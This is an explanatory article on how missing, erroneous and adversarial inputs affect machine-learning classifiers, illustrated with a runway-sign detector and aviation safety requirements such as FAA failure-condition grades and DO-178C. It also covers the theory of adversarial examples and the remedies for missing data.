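# Missing, erroneous and adversarial inputs to machine-learning classifiers, and the safety requirements that respond to them

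## Classifiers, sensors and the basic terms of aviation safety

A machine-learning classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, using a rule that an algorithm derived from examples. Classifiers sort medical scans, spoken words and camera images, and aircraft makers would like to use them for tasks such as recognising signs beside a runway. The program uses only the numbers it receives. If a sensor breaks, a cable corrupts the data or someone tampers with the scene, most classifiers still return a class, often with a high score. Aviation engineers have worked for decades on a similar problem with instruments and flight computers, which they handle through requirements for reliability, integrity, independence and separation. Those requirements are older than machine learning, and engineers and regulators are still working out how to apply them to trained components.

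### What a classifier computes

A classifier's input is a list of numbers called a feature vector. Each number, or feature, may be a direct measurement, such as airspeed, or a quantity computed from measurements, such as the average brightness of part of an image. The classifier is a function f that maps each feature vector in the set X of possible vectors to a list of scores, one per class. The class with the highest score becomes the output. Engineers usually obtain f by supervised learning. In this process, people collect examples with the right answer attached, and an algorithm adjusts the function's parameters to bring it as close as possible to the true relation between inputs and answers (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*).

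Suppose a classifier uses two features to decide whether a patch of an image shows a sign. The features are the share of red pixels, r, and a measure of how round the patch is, c, both between 0 and 1. Training has produced the sum s = 8r + 6c − 7. The score for "sign" is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and the score for "no sign" is 1 minus that. A patch with r = 0.7 and c = 0.8 gives s = 3.4 and a "sign" score of 0.97. Both scores are 0.5 along the line 8r + 6c = 7, which is the decision boundary, and the output switches class when a point crosses it. A deep neural network may have millions of parameters, and it takes thousands of pixel values instead of two features, so its boundary is a surface in thousands of dimensions. A small change to the input can sometimes move a point across that surface.

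A high score is not evidence that the input was valid, because the formula can also give high scores to impossible inputs. For example, if a glitch sets c to 5 for a patch with no red in it, s is 23 and the "sign" score is indistinguishable from 1.

A trained function makes mistakes even when its inputs are perfect. Delseny and colleagues trace these mistakes to three causes: the chosen type of function may be unable to match the true relation, the training examples are only a sample, and the training algorithm may not find the best fit. Errors in the input are a further source of mistakes.

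### From a runway sign to a list of numbers

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, studies an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, a neural network detects No Entry signs in the images, and the system warns the crew when the aircraft nears a forbidden area. The network is an object detector, which draws a box around the sign and identifies what the box contains. The classifier is the part that makes this identification.

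A lens focuses light from the sign on an image sensor, where each pixel builds up electric charge in proportion to the brightness. A converter turns the charge into a whole number, in many cameras between 0 and 255, and the camera's electronics assemble the numbers into a frame and send it over a data link. Pre-processing software then crops and rescales the frame so that it resembles the training images. The resulting array of numbers is the feature vector. For each frame, the network returns a detection or a non-detection, and post-processing software confirms a sign when enough of the last 12 frames contain one. The confirmation goes to the braking controller, which triggers the alert in the cockpit.

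Every one of these stages can spoil the signal. Dirt or low sun can hide the sign before any electronics are involved. A loose mount shifts the view, and a converter at its maximum output records every bright area as 255. The link can drop frames, repeat them or deliver them in the wrong order, and a wrong scaling factor in pre-processing can make every image unlike anything in the training set. Later stages receive only pixel values, and a dead camera may produce the same black frame as a working camera pointed at an unlit taxiway at night.

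Pai sets most of this aside to calculate how often the network itself may be wrong. The calculation assumes that the camera works, is correctly calibrated and has a stable mount, that the data arrive uncorrupted and in order, and that pre-processing introduces no adversarial changes. These assumptions are a fair way to isolate one problem, and the ways they can fail make a decent list of what can go wrong with an input.

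### Missing, erroneous and adversarial inputs

| Kind of input | What reaches the classifier | Example in the sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, flagged | No usable value, and a marker to that effect | The link fails and the receiver marks the frame invalid |
| Missing, unflagged | A filler value that looks like data | A dead camera yields black frames |
| Noise | The true value plus random scatter | Grainy images at dusk |
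| Bias | The true value plus a constant offset | Every pixel is 20 steps too bright |
| Drift | An offset that grows with time | The camera slowly tilts on its mount |
| Stuck value | The same value whatever the scene | The last good frame repeats |
| Spike | One brief, extreme value | A single white frame after a voltage surge |
| Stale or misordered data | A genuine value at the wrong time | Frames arrive two seconds late |
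| Adversarial | A value that someone altered to cause a wrong output | Stickers on the sign make the network miss it |

Flags let a system choose how to handle missing data. On ARINC 429, a data bus common in airliners, each 32-bit word has two status bits, and one of their settings means that no valid data are available. The receiver can then withhold its output or switch to another source. Without the flag, the software may well substitute a zero and continue. In the invented classifier above, replacing a lost roundness value with 0 changes s from 3.4 to −1.4, and the output becomes "no sign" with a score of 0.80.

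Some erroneous values are easy to catch, such as a spike outside the physical range. Stale and stuck data are harder to catch because each frame looks valid on its own. Pai's example has a top taxiing speed of 30 knots and a detection distance of 85 metres. At that speed, an image two seconds old shows the sign about 31 metres farther away than it is.

Unlike the other entries in the table, an adversarial input is deliberate, though it can take the form of any of them. An attacker looks for a change that pushes the image across the classifier's decision boundary, whereas noise alters the image without regard to that boundary. The camera may be working perfectly throughout. Researchers have fooled vision systems in the real world with stickers and similar modifications, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

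A classifier can also fail when its input is accurate and nobody has tampered with it. Suppose engineers trained the sign detector on images of dry, well-lit airports, and an airline then uses it at an airport under heavy snow. The camera accurately captures a half-buried sign, but the network misses it. The image lies outside the detector's operational design domain, the stated range of conditions and input values for which the engineers designed it. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) defines such a domain by parameters of the data, whereas makers of self-driving cars tend to list driving scenarios. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea as central to the certification guidelines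 that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency is developing.

The distinction matters because a broken cable has to be replaced, while a classifier that fails in snow may need more training images of snow. An input can be within the domain and still be wrong, as when a camera keeps sending a frozen frame of a clear taxiway, so checking the domain is not enough to show that an input is sound. The National Academies point out that a system in an open environment will meet new kinds of object even under the conditions for which it was built. They add that software which checks whether the system is still within its domain may itself depend on a learned component, and will then make errors too.

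### Failure conditions and how rare they must be

The seriousness of these problems depends on their effect on the aircraft. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines the basic safety terms for large aeroplanes in the United States and describes one acceptable way to comply with the agency's safety rules. A failure is an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended, and it includes both loss of function and malfunction. A sign detector that has stopped working and gives no alerts has lost its function, while one that is running but misses a sign, or raises an alarm where there is none, is malfunctioning. An error is a mistake by crew, maintenance staff or developers; it may cause a failure but does not count as one. A failure condition is the resulting effect on the aircraft and the people in or near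 it.

The FAA grades failure conditions by severity and attaches a probability to each grade. Developers also match these grades to development assurance levels, which set how rigorously they must develop a function or item.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None set | E |
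| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ | A |

The last figure, one in a billion, comes from a rough estimate. In the 1960s the British aviation authority, working on Concorde, estimated that there was about one severe accident per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. This gave a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. To avoid analysing every hazard jointly, the authority then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. The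 FAA has kept the number because experience in service has been good, but warns against relying on it alone. A single failure must not lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

In Pai's example, the loss and the malfunction of the sign alert are both rated minor, with an objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour, because the pilots are already looking out for signs and the alert is a backup. If the same detector alone controlled the brakes, its failures would have to be rated again.

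Adversarial inputs fit badly into this scheme. The FAA's analysis covers external events such as lightning and bird strikes, but its definition of "external event" excludes sabotage and other intentional acts, which the industry addresses in separate security documents. An average rate per flight hour also means little for an attack, because someone chooses when it happens.

### Why software has a level but no failure rate

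Relays corrode and metal fatigues, so a manufacturer can run a thousand identical parts and measure the failure rate per hour. A program does not wear out. If it gives a wrong output for a particular input and internal state, every copy in the fleet will do the same whenever that input and state recur. DO-178C, the industry's guidelines for airborne software, therefore ties software levels to the work developers do. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, quote DO-178C's warning that a software level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software".

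That work consists of reviews, tests, and records that trace each requirement to the code. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, counts 66 objectives in the 1992 edition of the guidelines, DO-178B. All of them apply at level A, 65 at level B, 57 at level C and 28 at level D. The severity grades have tolerable failure rates, but the objectives all concern correctness, and Rushby notes that it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures per hour. One answer, which Rushby credits to Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, is that a higher level raises the probability that the software contains no dangerous faults.

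Some researchers think software should be assigned a failure probability. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that although a program fails systematically, nobody knows when the input that triggers the failure will turn up, so failures in service can be treated as random. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, accepts statistical evidence of this kind. Daniels and Tudor reply with the example of a program that counts its own runs in a 16-bit counter. It works 65,535 times and then fails with certainty when the counter returns to zero. The example is a good argument against extrapolating from past success, but a weaker one against the existence of a failure probability. The dispute hardly matters in practice for the strictest requirements, because to support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour with 99 per cent confidence, IEC 61508 calls for 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or about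 525,000 years for a single copy. It matters far more at 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴, the range that applies to the sign detector, where testing is feasible.

Learned components have reopened the question of whether to assign software a probability of failure. A network that no longer learns in use is as deterministic as any other program, but its developers know that it is wrong on some fraction of inputs and do not expect to eliminate every error. Pai therefore gives the component both an assurance level and a numerical objective. The probability of failure is then the long-run fraction of wrong responses when each kind of input occurs as often as it does in service. This probability depends on the inputs as much as on the network, so a miss rate measured on clean daylight images does not apply to an aircraft whose camera has frozen.

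### Reliability, integrity, independence and separation

*Reliability* is the probability that a function performs as required for a stated period under stated conditions. For the sign detector, it is the probability that every No Entry sign the aircraft approaches during one taxi leads to a confirmed detection.

*Integrity* is the assurance that an output is correct or that the user gets a timely warning not to rely on it. No output from the sign detector means "no sign ahead", so if the camera fails, the detector loses its integrity unless the crew promptly get a message that the detector is unavailable.

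*Independence* means that one failure or error does not cause another or make it more likely. Two sign detectors with separate cameras are not independent if both run the same network, because a sign that causes an error in one will probably cause an error in the other.

*Separation* is an arrangement of hardware, software, wiring or data paths that stops one part from affecting another except through defined interfaces. For example, the sign detector might run on its own processor with its own power supply and send only confirmations to the braking controller, so that a crash in the detector cannot halt the controller.

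These terms overlap in ordinary speech, but a design can satisfy one and fail another. A detector that issues a warning and shuts down at every doubtful frame has high integrity but poor reliability. The FAA's circular lists separation as one of several techniques for establishing independence, and any failures that an applicant cannot show to be independent count as a single failure. Failures of two detectors that run the same neural network could therefore count as one, even if the detectors have separate housings and wiring.

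## Why a learned classifier can change its answer sharply

The invented sign classifier changed its answer when one of its two inputs dropped to zero. Real image classifiers have thousands of inputs, so losing one often does no harm. But a tiny change in every input, or a large change in a single one, can reverse a confident answer. Researchers have proposed several causes and disagree about how much each one matters. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reviews the past decade's theories about adversarial inputs and finds no consensus.

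### Small errors that add up

The sign classifier's sum, 8r + 6c − 7, is a small case of the general form s = w·x + b. Here w·x is the sum of each feature xᵢ times its weight wᵢ, and b is a constant. A positive s gives the first class and a negative s the second. Suppose that every feature is off by an amount e. The change in s is largest when each error has the same sign as its weight, because then no two contributions cancel:

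largest change in s = e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 10,000 features, weights of 0.01 and e = 0.01, s rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0. Errors with the opposite signs lower s by the same amount. If s was 0.5, these errors lower it to −0.5, and the score for the first class drops from 0.62 to 0.38.

Random errors of the same size have a much smaller effect. If each error is +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is e times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. With equal weights, the change from aligned errors grows in proportion to the number of features, while the typical change from random errors grows in proportion to its square root. Aligned errors therefore have 100 times the effect here, and would have about 390 times the effect for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains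 150,528 numbers.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this argument to explain adversarial inputs in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A camera that records 8 bits per pixel discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier should ignore changes of that size. Yet such changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in s. Goodfellow and his colleagues tested the idea on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. When they changed every pixel's value by a quarter of the full range in the most damaging direction, the error rate rose to 99 per cent, although people can still read such digits.

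The same arithmetic applies to some ordinary faults. A bias adds the same error e to every feature, so s changes by e times the sum of the weights. If the positive and negative weights balance, s barely changes. If all the weights are positive, as in the numerical example, a uniform brightness error changes s as much as the worst deliberate change of the same size.

Many deep networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is linear in pieces, because it computes one weighted sum in one region of the input space and a different one in the next. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks are close enough to linear for small errors to add up as they do in a linear classifier. Later work has cast doubt on this. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that images and their adversarial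 versions lay in different linear regions, and that the path between them was less linear than a path in a random direction. According to *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), some linear classifiers are not vulnerable to adversarial inputs at all. Small errors do add up, but being roughly linear is not enough to make a classifier fragile, and it does not accurately describe how networks behave near adversarial inputs.

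Networks with curved units instead of ReLUs can also be fragile. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks, a standard design for images, with random weights and two classes. They proved that a change of about ‖x‖/√d is usually enough to reverse the answer, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector and d is the number of features. For an image of 32 by 32 colour pixels, d is 3,072 and 1/√d is about 1.8 per cent, though the theorem leaves open a constant factor that depends on the network's design. Because the weights are random, the result does not automatically carry over to trained networks.

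Some researchers have looked for a similar sum inside the network. Networks seem to represent more concepts than a layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions for different concepts then overlap, so activating one concept slightly activates others. Suppose 100 concepts each overlap with the concept "sign" by 0.05, and a real sign gives a reading of 1. An ordinary image without a sign might fully activate two of the 100, which adds 0.1 to the reading for "sign". An attacker who activates all 100 at a strength of 0.2 adds 100 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1.0, as much as a real sign would. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) builds on a 2022 demonstration that attacks can exploit this overlap in toy models. It explains that training can produce thresholds that suppress the usual total from overlapping concepts but fail when the total exceeds its normal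 range.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on small networks with a deliberately narrow layer, for which they could calculate the best possible attack. The attacks a search algorithm found had an average similarity to the best attack of between 0.92 and 0.97, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause. Attacks on larger image classifiers had the structure the theory predicts, but this is weaker evidence because the best attack on those networks is unknown.

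### Where the training data leave the function free

A lost signal usually makes one number very wrong rather than thousands slightly wrong. Before training, engineers often standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If an airspeed feature has a mean of 140 knots and a standard deviation of 10, a reading of 150 knots becomes 1, and nearly all the training values lie between −3 and 3. If the signal drops out and the software substitutes 0 knots, that value becomes (0 − 140)/10 = −14.

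With a weight of 1, this lowers s by 14 compared with an average reading. In this kind of classifier, the odds of a class (its probability divided by that of the alternative) are e^s, so the lost signal multiplies the odds of the other class by e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. Suppose the true airspeed is 140 knots and the other features give s = 5. The classifier's score would be 0.993 with the correct reading, but losing the signal lowers s to −9, and the classifier gives the opposite answer with a score of 0.9999.

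The weight may have been reasonable. Within the range of the training data, airspeed could change the odds by a factor of about 20 in either direction. The training examples contained no information about what should happen at −14, so the classifier extends the straight line. Limiting the standardised value to between −4 and 4 would reduce the factor to about 55. Replacing the reading with the mean would make the classifier treat the airspeed as average. Both are improvements, but neither alerts anyone that the sensor has failed.

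Training can also leave weights undetermined when no value is extreme. Suppose the aircraft has two airspeed probes, each with its own feature, and that they agreed perfectly throughout training. Only the sum of their two weights then affects the results on the training data. Common training algorithms start from random weights and adjust each one in proportion to its feature, so the two weights always receive equal adjustments and the difference between them never changes. If they start at 2 and −2 and the best sum is 1, they end at 2.5 and −1.5. This pair fits the training data as well as 0.5 and 0.5 would. But when the second probe's reading drops to zero, s rises by 21, whereas with equal weights it would fall by 7.

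Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved something similar for small networks. They assume that the training data all lie in a flat subspace of the input space, as the readings of the two matching probes lie on a line. Training does not change the parts of the first-layer weights that point out of this subspace. Those parts keep their random starting values, and small changes to an input in those directions can reverse the answer. Photographs come close to meeting the assumption. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images with 3,072 numbers each, 216 directions account for 95 per cent of the variance. The proof covers only networks in which training changes just one layer.

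Melamed and colleagues also show that smaller starting weights or a penalty on squared weights can make such a network more robust. For the two probes, the penalty pulls the weights towards 0.5 each, because that pair has the smallest sum of squares of any pair adding up to 1. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had earlier proposed a related geometric alternative to the linear explanation, in which the decision boundary can tilt until it runs very close to the data in directions where the data hardly vary.

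### Dependence on a few features

A classifier can be fragile even in directions that the training data cover well. If one feature predicts the class much better than the rest, training usually gives it a large weight. Suppose two classifiers both reach s = 4 for the same input. In the first, one feature contributes 5 and two others contribute −0.5 each. In the second, eight features contribute 0.5 each. If the first classifier loses the contribution of 5, its sum falls to −1 and its answer changes, whereas losing any one contribution lowers the second classifier's sum only to 3.5.

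*Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) trains a classifier on the assumption that an opponent may delete the K most useful features from each example. A deleted feature, like one from a failed sensor, is set to zero. Let y be +1 or −1 according to the true class, and let s be the classifier's score, in which feature xᵢ has weight wᵢ. A standard linear method, the support vector machine, penalises an example by 1 − y·s whenever that number is positive. The paper's method uses 1 − y·s + t instead, where t is the sum of the K largest products y·wᵢ·xᵢ, the amount by which y·s falls if those K features are set to zero.

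They tried the method on artificial data with 20 features, where the true rule gave the first feature a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of −2. The more often they deleted the first feature from the test data, the more errors the support vector machine made, while the error rate of their own method stayed roughly constant. Their method also lost less accuracy than the standard method when pixels were missing from handwritten digits.

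Ordinary ways to keep weights small do not reliably prevent this dependence. In *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features* (2009), Dekel, Shamir and Xiao point out that a penalty on squared weights still allows one large weight if one feature is especially informative. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights makes the problem worse, because it encourages solutions that use few features. They instead limit the size of the largest weight, which spreads the weight over many features. This works only if the features are redundant, because no choice of weights can make up for losing the only sensor that measures the relevant quantity.

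Spreading the weight over many features protects much better against a lost feature or random noise, but it does not reduce the largest shift that small errors can cause. A single weight of 100 and 10,000 weights of 0.01 have the same sum of absolute values, so errors of 0.01 in each feature can shift s by 1.0 in both cases. With the spread weights, an attacker has to alter thousands of features to get the full effect.

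A classifier may depend on a feature that is not part of the object. The National Academies describe a system that used snow in the background as critical evidence for telling bears from dogs.

### High scores far from the data

A standard classifier has no output for "none of these". The network computes a raw value fₖ for each class k, and the softmax formula converts these values into scores that add up to 1. The score for class k is e^(fₖ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes. Some class therefore gets the highest score whatever the input is, and even a strange input need not give all classes similar scores.

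Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor α makes a ReLU network highly confident in its prediction. The network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region the raw value of each class is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. As α grows, the input eventually stays in one region, where each class's raw value changes at a constant rate and the class with the highest rate pulls ahead. For example, if two classes have rates of 0.2 and 0.1, the gap between them is 0.1α, ignoring the constants. The leading softmax score is then 0.73 at α = 10, 0.993 at α = 50 and 0.99995 at α = 100. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical weights in a region.

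Engineers sometimes divide the raw values by a constant to make the scores more moderate, but a larger α then produces the same score. They may also reject inputs whose highest score is low, but this does not catch inputs whose highest score is close to 1.

The theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not cover pixel values, which have a fixed range. It is more relevant to measurements such as altitude or pressure, which a wrong unit or scaling factor can push far outside the training range.

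For images, the evidence is mixed. Goodfellow and colleagues gave 10,000 patterns of random noise to a network for recognising handwritten digits. The network gave some digit a score above 0.5 in 98 per cent of cases, and the average score in those cases was 0.93. However, the noise included negative values and values above 1, which no digit image contains. By contrast, in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that across eight datasets of images and text, the networks' outputs tended to approach a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant was often close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. Kang and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's built-in constants determine the output. They also found exceptions, including adversarial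 inputs.

A statistically cautious guess may still be dangerous. If 95 per cent of the training frames contain no sign, the best guess without any information from the image is "no sign" with a score of 0.95. A sign detector with a damaged camera could drift towards that answer, and the crew would get no alert.

Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it step by step until a network gave a chosen class a score above 0.9. For a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, the results still looked like noise to a person. By one measure, they varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while photographs of a single class vary in only about 10 to 20. If the inputs that the network confidently labels "cat" fill nearly the whole space, any picture of a dog must be close to one of them.

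A simplified geometric model shows how much the dimension matters. The expected squared distance between two random images of this size is 512. The expected squared distance from a random image to a low-dimensional set is still about 500, but to a set with the full number of dimensions it is only about 50. Among 18 real networks, those that resisted adversarial inputs better had confident sets of lower dimension, although even the best had a dimension of about 250. This is only a correlation, and no one had trained these networks specifically to reduce the dimension. The measurements of distance and dimension are also not independent, because if noise needs only a slight adjustment to be classified as a "cat", the adjusted images will keep most of the noise's high dimension. The finding that confident inputs lie close to everything is therefore better supported than the claim that dimension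 is the cause.

### Margins and Lipschitz constants

Two quantities give a guaranteed minimum for how far an input must move before the classifier's answer can change. The margin, m, is the gap between the highest and second-highest raw values for a given input. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the distance the input moves.

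Suppose L applies to the gap between the leading class and each of the others. If the input moves a distance r, each gap shrinks by at most L × r. The smallest gap was m, so all of them remain positive as long as L × r is less than m. The answer therefore cannot change if

r < m/L.

For a two-class weighted sum, m is the absolute value of s and L is the length of the weight vector, √(w₁² + … + wₙ²). The formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary in this case. The sign classifier has weights of 8 and 6, so L is 10. For the patch with s = 3.4, the safe radius is 0.34. Losing the roundness value moved the input by 0.8, well outside that radius.

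The radius depends on how one measures distance. If r is the largest error in any single feature, L becomes the sum of the absolute weights, and the sign classifier's radius is 3.4/14, or about 0.24. The difference is much greater with many features. For the classifier with 10,000 weights of 0.01 and s = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 in straight-line distance but only 0.005 per feature.

L is hard to calculate exactly for deep networks, but multiplying together the greatest factor by which each layer can stretch distances gives a simple upper limit. For ten layers that can each double a distance, the limit is 1,024. The guaranteed radius for a margin of 5 is then only about 0.005, though the answer may stay the same over a much larger distance. Developers can train networks to have a smaller L, but Melamed and colleagues cite proofs that, under certain assumptions, a network needs many parameters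 to fit its training data exactly while keeping L small.

A classifier's answer can be wrong even if it stays the same over a wide radius around the input. A wide radius can also be harmful, because a small change in the input sometimes reflects a real change in the world. If two runway signs differ by a single character and the radius around one includes the other, the classifier will give both the same answer. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that linear classifiers have adversarial inputs where their own boundary is closer to the input than the true boundary is.

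These bounds are most useful against small errors. With a weight of 1 on standardised airspeed and a margin of 5, the classifier tolerates an airspeed error of up to 50 knots if the other inputs are correct, but the lost signal caused an error of 140 knots.

### Comparison with hand-written code

Conventional software can change its output just as sharply. A hand-written stall warning that sounds below 110 knots switches on between 110.1 and 109.9 knots. It has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its output jumps. In this narrow sense, many learned classifiers are smoother than ordinary code. If the airspeed signal drops out and the software reads zero, the warning sounds even when the aircraft is flying faster than 110 knots. Other programs may divide by the missing value and crash.

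With hand-written code, however, engineers can decide in advance how the program should respond to invalid data. They can require the stall warning to ignore any airspeed that carries an invalid flag, or any reading below 40 knots in flight, and to display a failure message instead. A reviewer can find the lines that do this, and a tester can feed in a zero and check the result. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), a report from an aerospace research consortium, explains that established assurance processes depend on explicitly specified behaviour that engineers can trace to the design, including source code. A neural network has source code too, but most of it multiplies and adds. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and no written requirement corresponds to any particular weight.

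The National Academies describe the data as the real specification of a learned component. This specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs, so safety depends on assuming that the function behaves smoothly between the examples. Invalid inputs, such as the airspeed of zero, often do not lie between examples, so the assumption does not cover them.

Still, learning is only part of the difference. Engineers can put the same airspeed check in front of a classifier, and anyone can work out how 8r + 6c − 7 responds to any values of r and c. Images are much harder because every pixel in a corrupted frame may have a legal value, and no simple rule separates all valid frames from all invalid ones. A hand-written vision program would have the same problem. Learning adds the further problem that developers did not write the function and cannot easily review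 it line by line.

### Models that change less sharply

Some learned models, such as radial basis function (RBF) networks, become less confident when the input is unfamiliar. An RBF network compares the input with stored examples, each of which contributes a weight multiplied by e^(−γd²), where d is its distance from the input and γ is a positive constant. Far from all the examples, every contribution is close to zero, so the raw values for the classes are nearly equal. Hein and colleagues proved that the scores then approach 1/K, where K is the number of classes. In the airspeed example, with γ = 1, a stored example at the average speed contributes its weight times e⁻¹⁹⁶, and a two-class network gives each class a score of about 0.5. A rule that rejects inputs with low scores would reject this one.

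Resistance to adversarial changes can come with worse performance on ordinary inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a simple RBF network on adversarial versions of handwritten digits. It was wrong 55 per cent of the time, but its average confidence score on those mistakes was only 0.012. However, its average score on unaltered digits was just 0.61, and RBF units generalise poorly because ordinary transformations of an image change their output too much. Deeper RBF networks that resisted adversarial changes made many errors even on their training data.

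*Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) finds a similar contrast in dense Hopfield networks, which store patterns and retrieve the one that matches the input. These networks resist adversarial changes much better when they store whole prototypes than when they store separate features. The theory also suggests why large feature-based networks are often more robust than small ones, so resistance does not always require storing prototypes.

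Decision trees avoid the airspeed problem in another way. They compare each feature with fixed thresholds, so a standardised value of −14 has the same effect as any other value below the lowest threshold. Their output changes in steps, however, so a tiny error near a threshold can send the input down a different branch.

Developers can also keep a ReLU network and change how they train it. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training set and trained the network to give all classes equal scores on them. The network could still give highly confident answers close to the noise images, so they also trained it on the variations within a fixed distance that produced the most confident answers. This greatly reduced its confidence on noise and on unrelated pictures, with similar accuracy on the original task. The theorem about distant inputs still applies, because the retrained network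 is still made of ReLU units. A feature without a natural upper limit therefore still needs a range check.

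## Missing and erroneous inputs: what tests show

A missing or wrong input can reverse a classifier's answer. Researchers measure how much accuracy a real system loses by removing or corrupting its inputs and testing it again, because they cannot calculate the loss from the mathematics alone. The results depend on which inputs are missing and under what conditions.

### Three kinds of missing data

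Statisticians classify missing data by what makes a value more likely to be missing, a scheme that dates to Donald Rubin's work in 1976. Let x_obs be the observed values, x_mis the true values of the missing ones, and m the pattern of which values are missing.

Data are *missing completely at random* if P(m | x_obs, x_mis) = P(m), meaning that the pattern of gaps, m, does not depend on any of the values, observed or missing. A connector that works loose at unpredictable moments nearly meets this condition.

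Data are *missing at random* if P(m | x_obs, x_mis) = P(m | x_obs). The name is misleading, because the gaps may follow a strong pattern as long as the recorded values account for it. For example, an aircraft's camera may shut down in extreme cold while the aircraft still records the temperature.

Data are *missing not at random* if the probability of a gap depends on the missing values even after accounting for the recorded ones. Suppose a probe measures how much supercooled water a cloud contains, so that a classifier can warn of icing, but ice also clogs the probe. In 1,000 minutes of flight, the water content is low for 900 minutes and high for 100. The probe drops out in 1 per cent of the low minutes and 40 per cent of the high ones, so 9 low readings and 40 high readings are missing. Only 6 per cent of the recorded readings are high, but 82 per cent of the missing ones would have been,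 so an engineer who fills every gap with "low", the most common recorded value, is usually wrong.

The probe works 95 per cent of the time, but its readings are missing for 40 per cent of the minutes that matter most. A test that deletes 5 per cent of the readings at random would not reveal this. No one can tell from the data alone whether values are missing at random, because checking would require the missing readings, so engineers have to know how the sensor fails. *Fault Detection and Classification of Aerospace Sensors* (2022) attributes most accidents involving airspeed faults to ice or rain in the Pitot tube, the forward-facing probe that measures air pressure. Snow can likewise cover a camera just when runway signs are hardest to see.

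### Five remedies

The invented sign classifier, s = 8r + 6c − 7, shows how the remedies differ. Suppose it receives a patch with redness r = 0.7 but no value for roundness c. In the training data, half of the patches this red were signs with a roundness of 0.8, and half were vehicles with a roundness of 0.1. With the correct roundness, a sign would score 0.97 and a vehicle 0.31.

The simplest remedy is a default value. As before, zero gives a "sign" score of 0.20. If the average roundness of all training patches is 0.3, using that average gives 0.60. A default does not depend on the other features.

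Imputation estimates the missing value from the available features. Patches with a redness of 0.7 have an average roundness of 0.45, which gives a score of 0.79. But no object in the example has a roundness of 0.45, and the single estimate hides two very different possibilities. Multiple imputation tries several plausible values and averages the resulting scores, which gives (0.97 + 0.31)/2 = 0.64, closer to the true proportion of signs, one half. However, both methods learn from recorded values, so if the missing values differ from the recorded ones, they fail in the same way as the engineer with the clogged probe.

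A missing-value indicator is an extra feature, m, which is 1 when the roundness is missing and 0 otherwise. The classifier becomes s = 8r + 6c − 7 + vm, with c set to 0 whenever it is missing. In a linear classifier, this is the same as using v/6 as the default roundness, except that training chooses v from examples with known answers. Setting v to 1.4 would bring the score for this patch to exactly 0.5. The indicator also lets the classifier use a missing reading as evidence, and in the icing example it is strong evidence of ice. If the manufacturer fits a better heater and the remaining dropouts are random, a missing reading no longer indicates ice, but the classifier will keep treating it as a sign of ice until someone retrains it.

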